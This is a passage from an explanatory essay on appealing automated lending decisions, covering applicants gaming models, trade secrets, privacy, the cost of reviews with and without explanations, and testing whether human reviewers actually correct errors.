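Giving applicants more control could make it easier for them to game the model, especially if they can test how different inputs change its decision. An appeal based on payslips carries less risk, since the applicant has to prove a fact that bears on her ability to repay. She could forge the payslips, but lenders already have to guard against that. Knowing why a lender considers debt also doesn't help an applicant conceal money she owes her sister.

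Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse a remedy than to refuse publication. The Houston judge thought the district could stop relying on the secret scores without SAS having to publish its formula. A lender could also correct Mara's income while keeping its formula confidential. Privacy is a more serious problem when people want to compare cases, because the records contain other applicants' personal information. An auditor or union could work with records that omit names, although unusual combinations of facts might still identify someone.

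The number of appeals depends partly on the explanations people get. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 1,000 of them wrongly, and reviewing an appeal takes half an hour and costs €20. As in the earlier example, half of those refused appeal if they get no explanation. If they get an informative one, 30% of those rightly refused and 70% of those wrongly refused appeal.

| | No explanation | Informative explanation |
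|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 5,000 | 3,400 |
| Cost of reviews | €100,000 | €68,000 |
| Mistakes corrected if reviewers find them all | 500 | 700 |
| Cost per corrected mistake | €200 | €97 |

A lender that explains its decisions well would therefore spend less and correct more mistakes. If its reviewers noticed only half of the mistakes, each correction would cost about €194, still far less than the €600 the loan was worth to Mara in the earlier example.

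But some reviews are only a formality. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a public register's assurance that caseworkers have the final say over the recommendations of Avola, a decision-support tool. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may see the tool as objective or feel pressure to follow it. The Amsterdam appeal court reached a similar conclusion about Uber's staff, but only after years of litigation.

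A lender could find out much sooner whether its reviewers correct mistakes by adding 50 files with known mistakes to their ordinary work. If they corrected only 10, the lender would know that most appeals like Mara's were failing to get mistakes corrected. An outside auditor should choose the files and publish the result, since a lender could plant obvious mistakes to make its reviews look effective.
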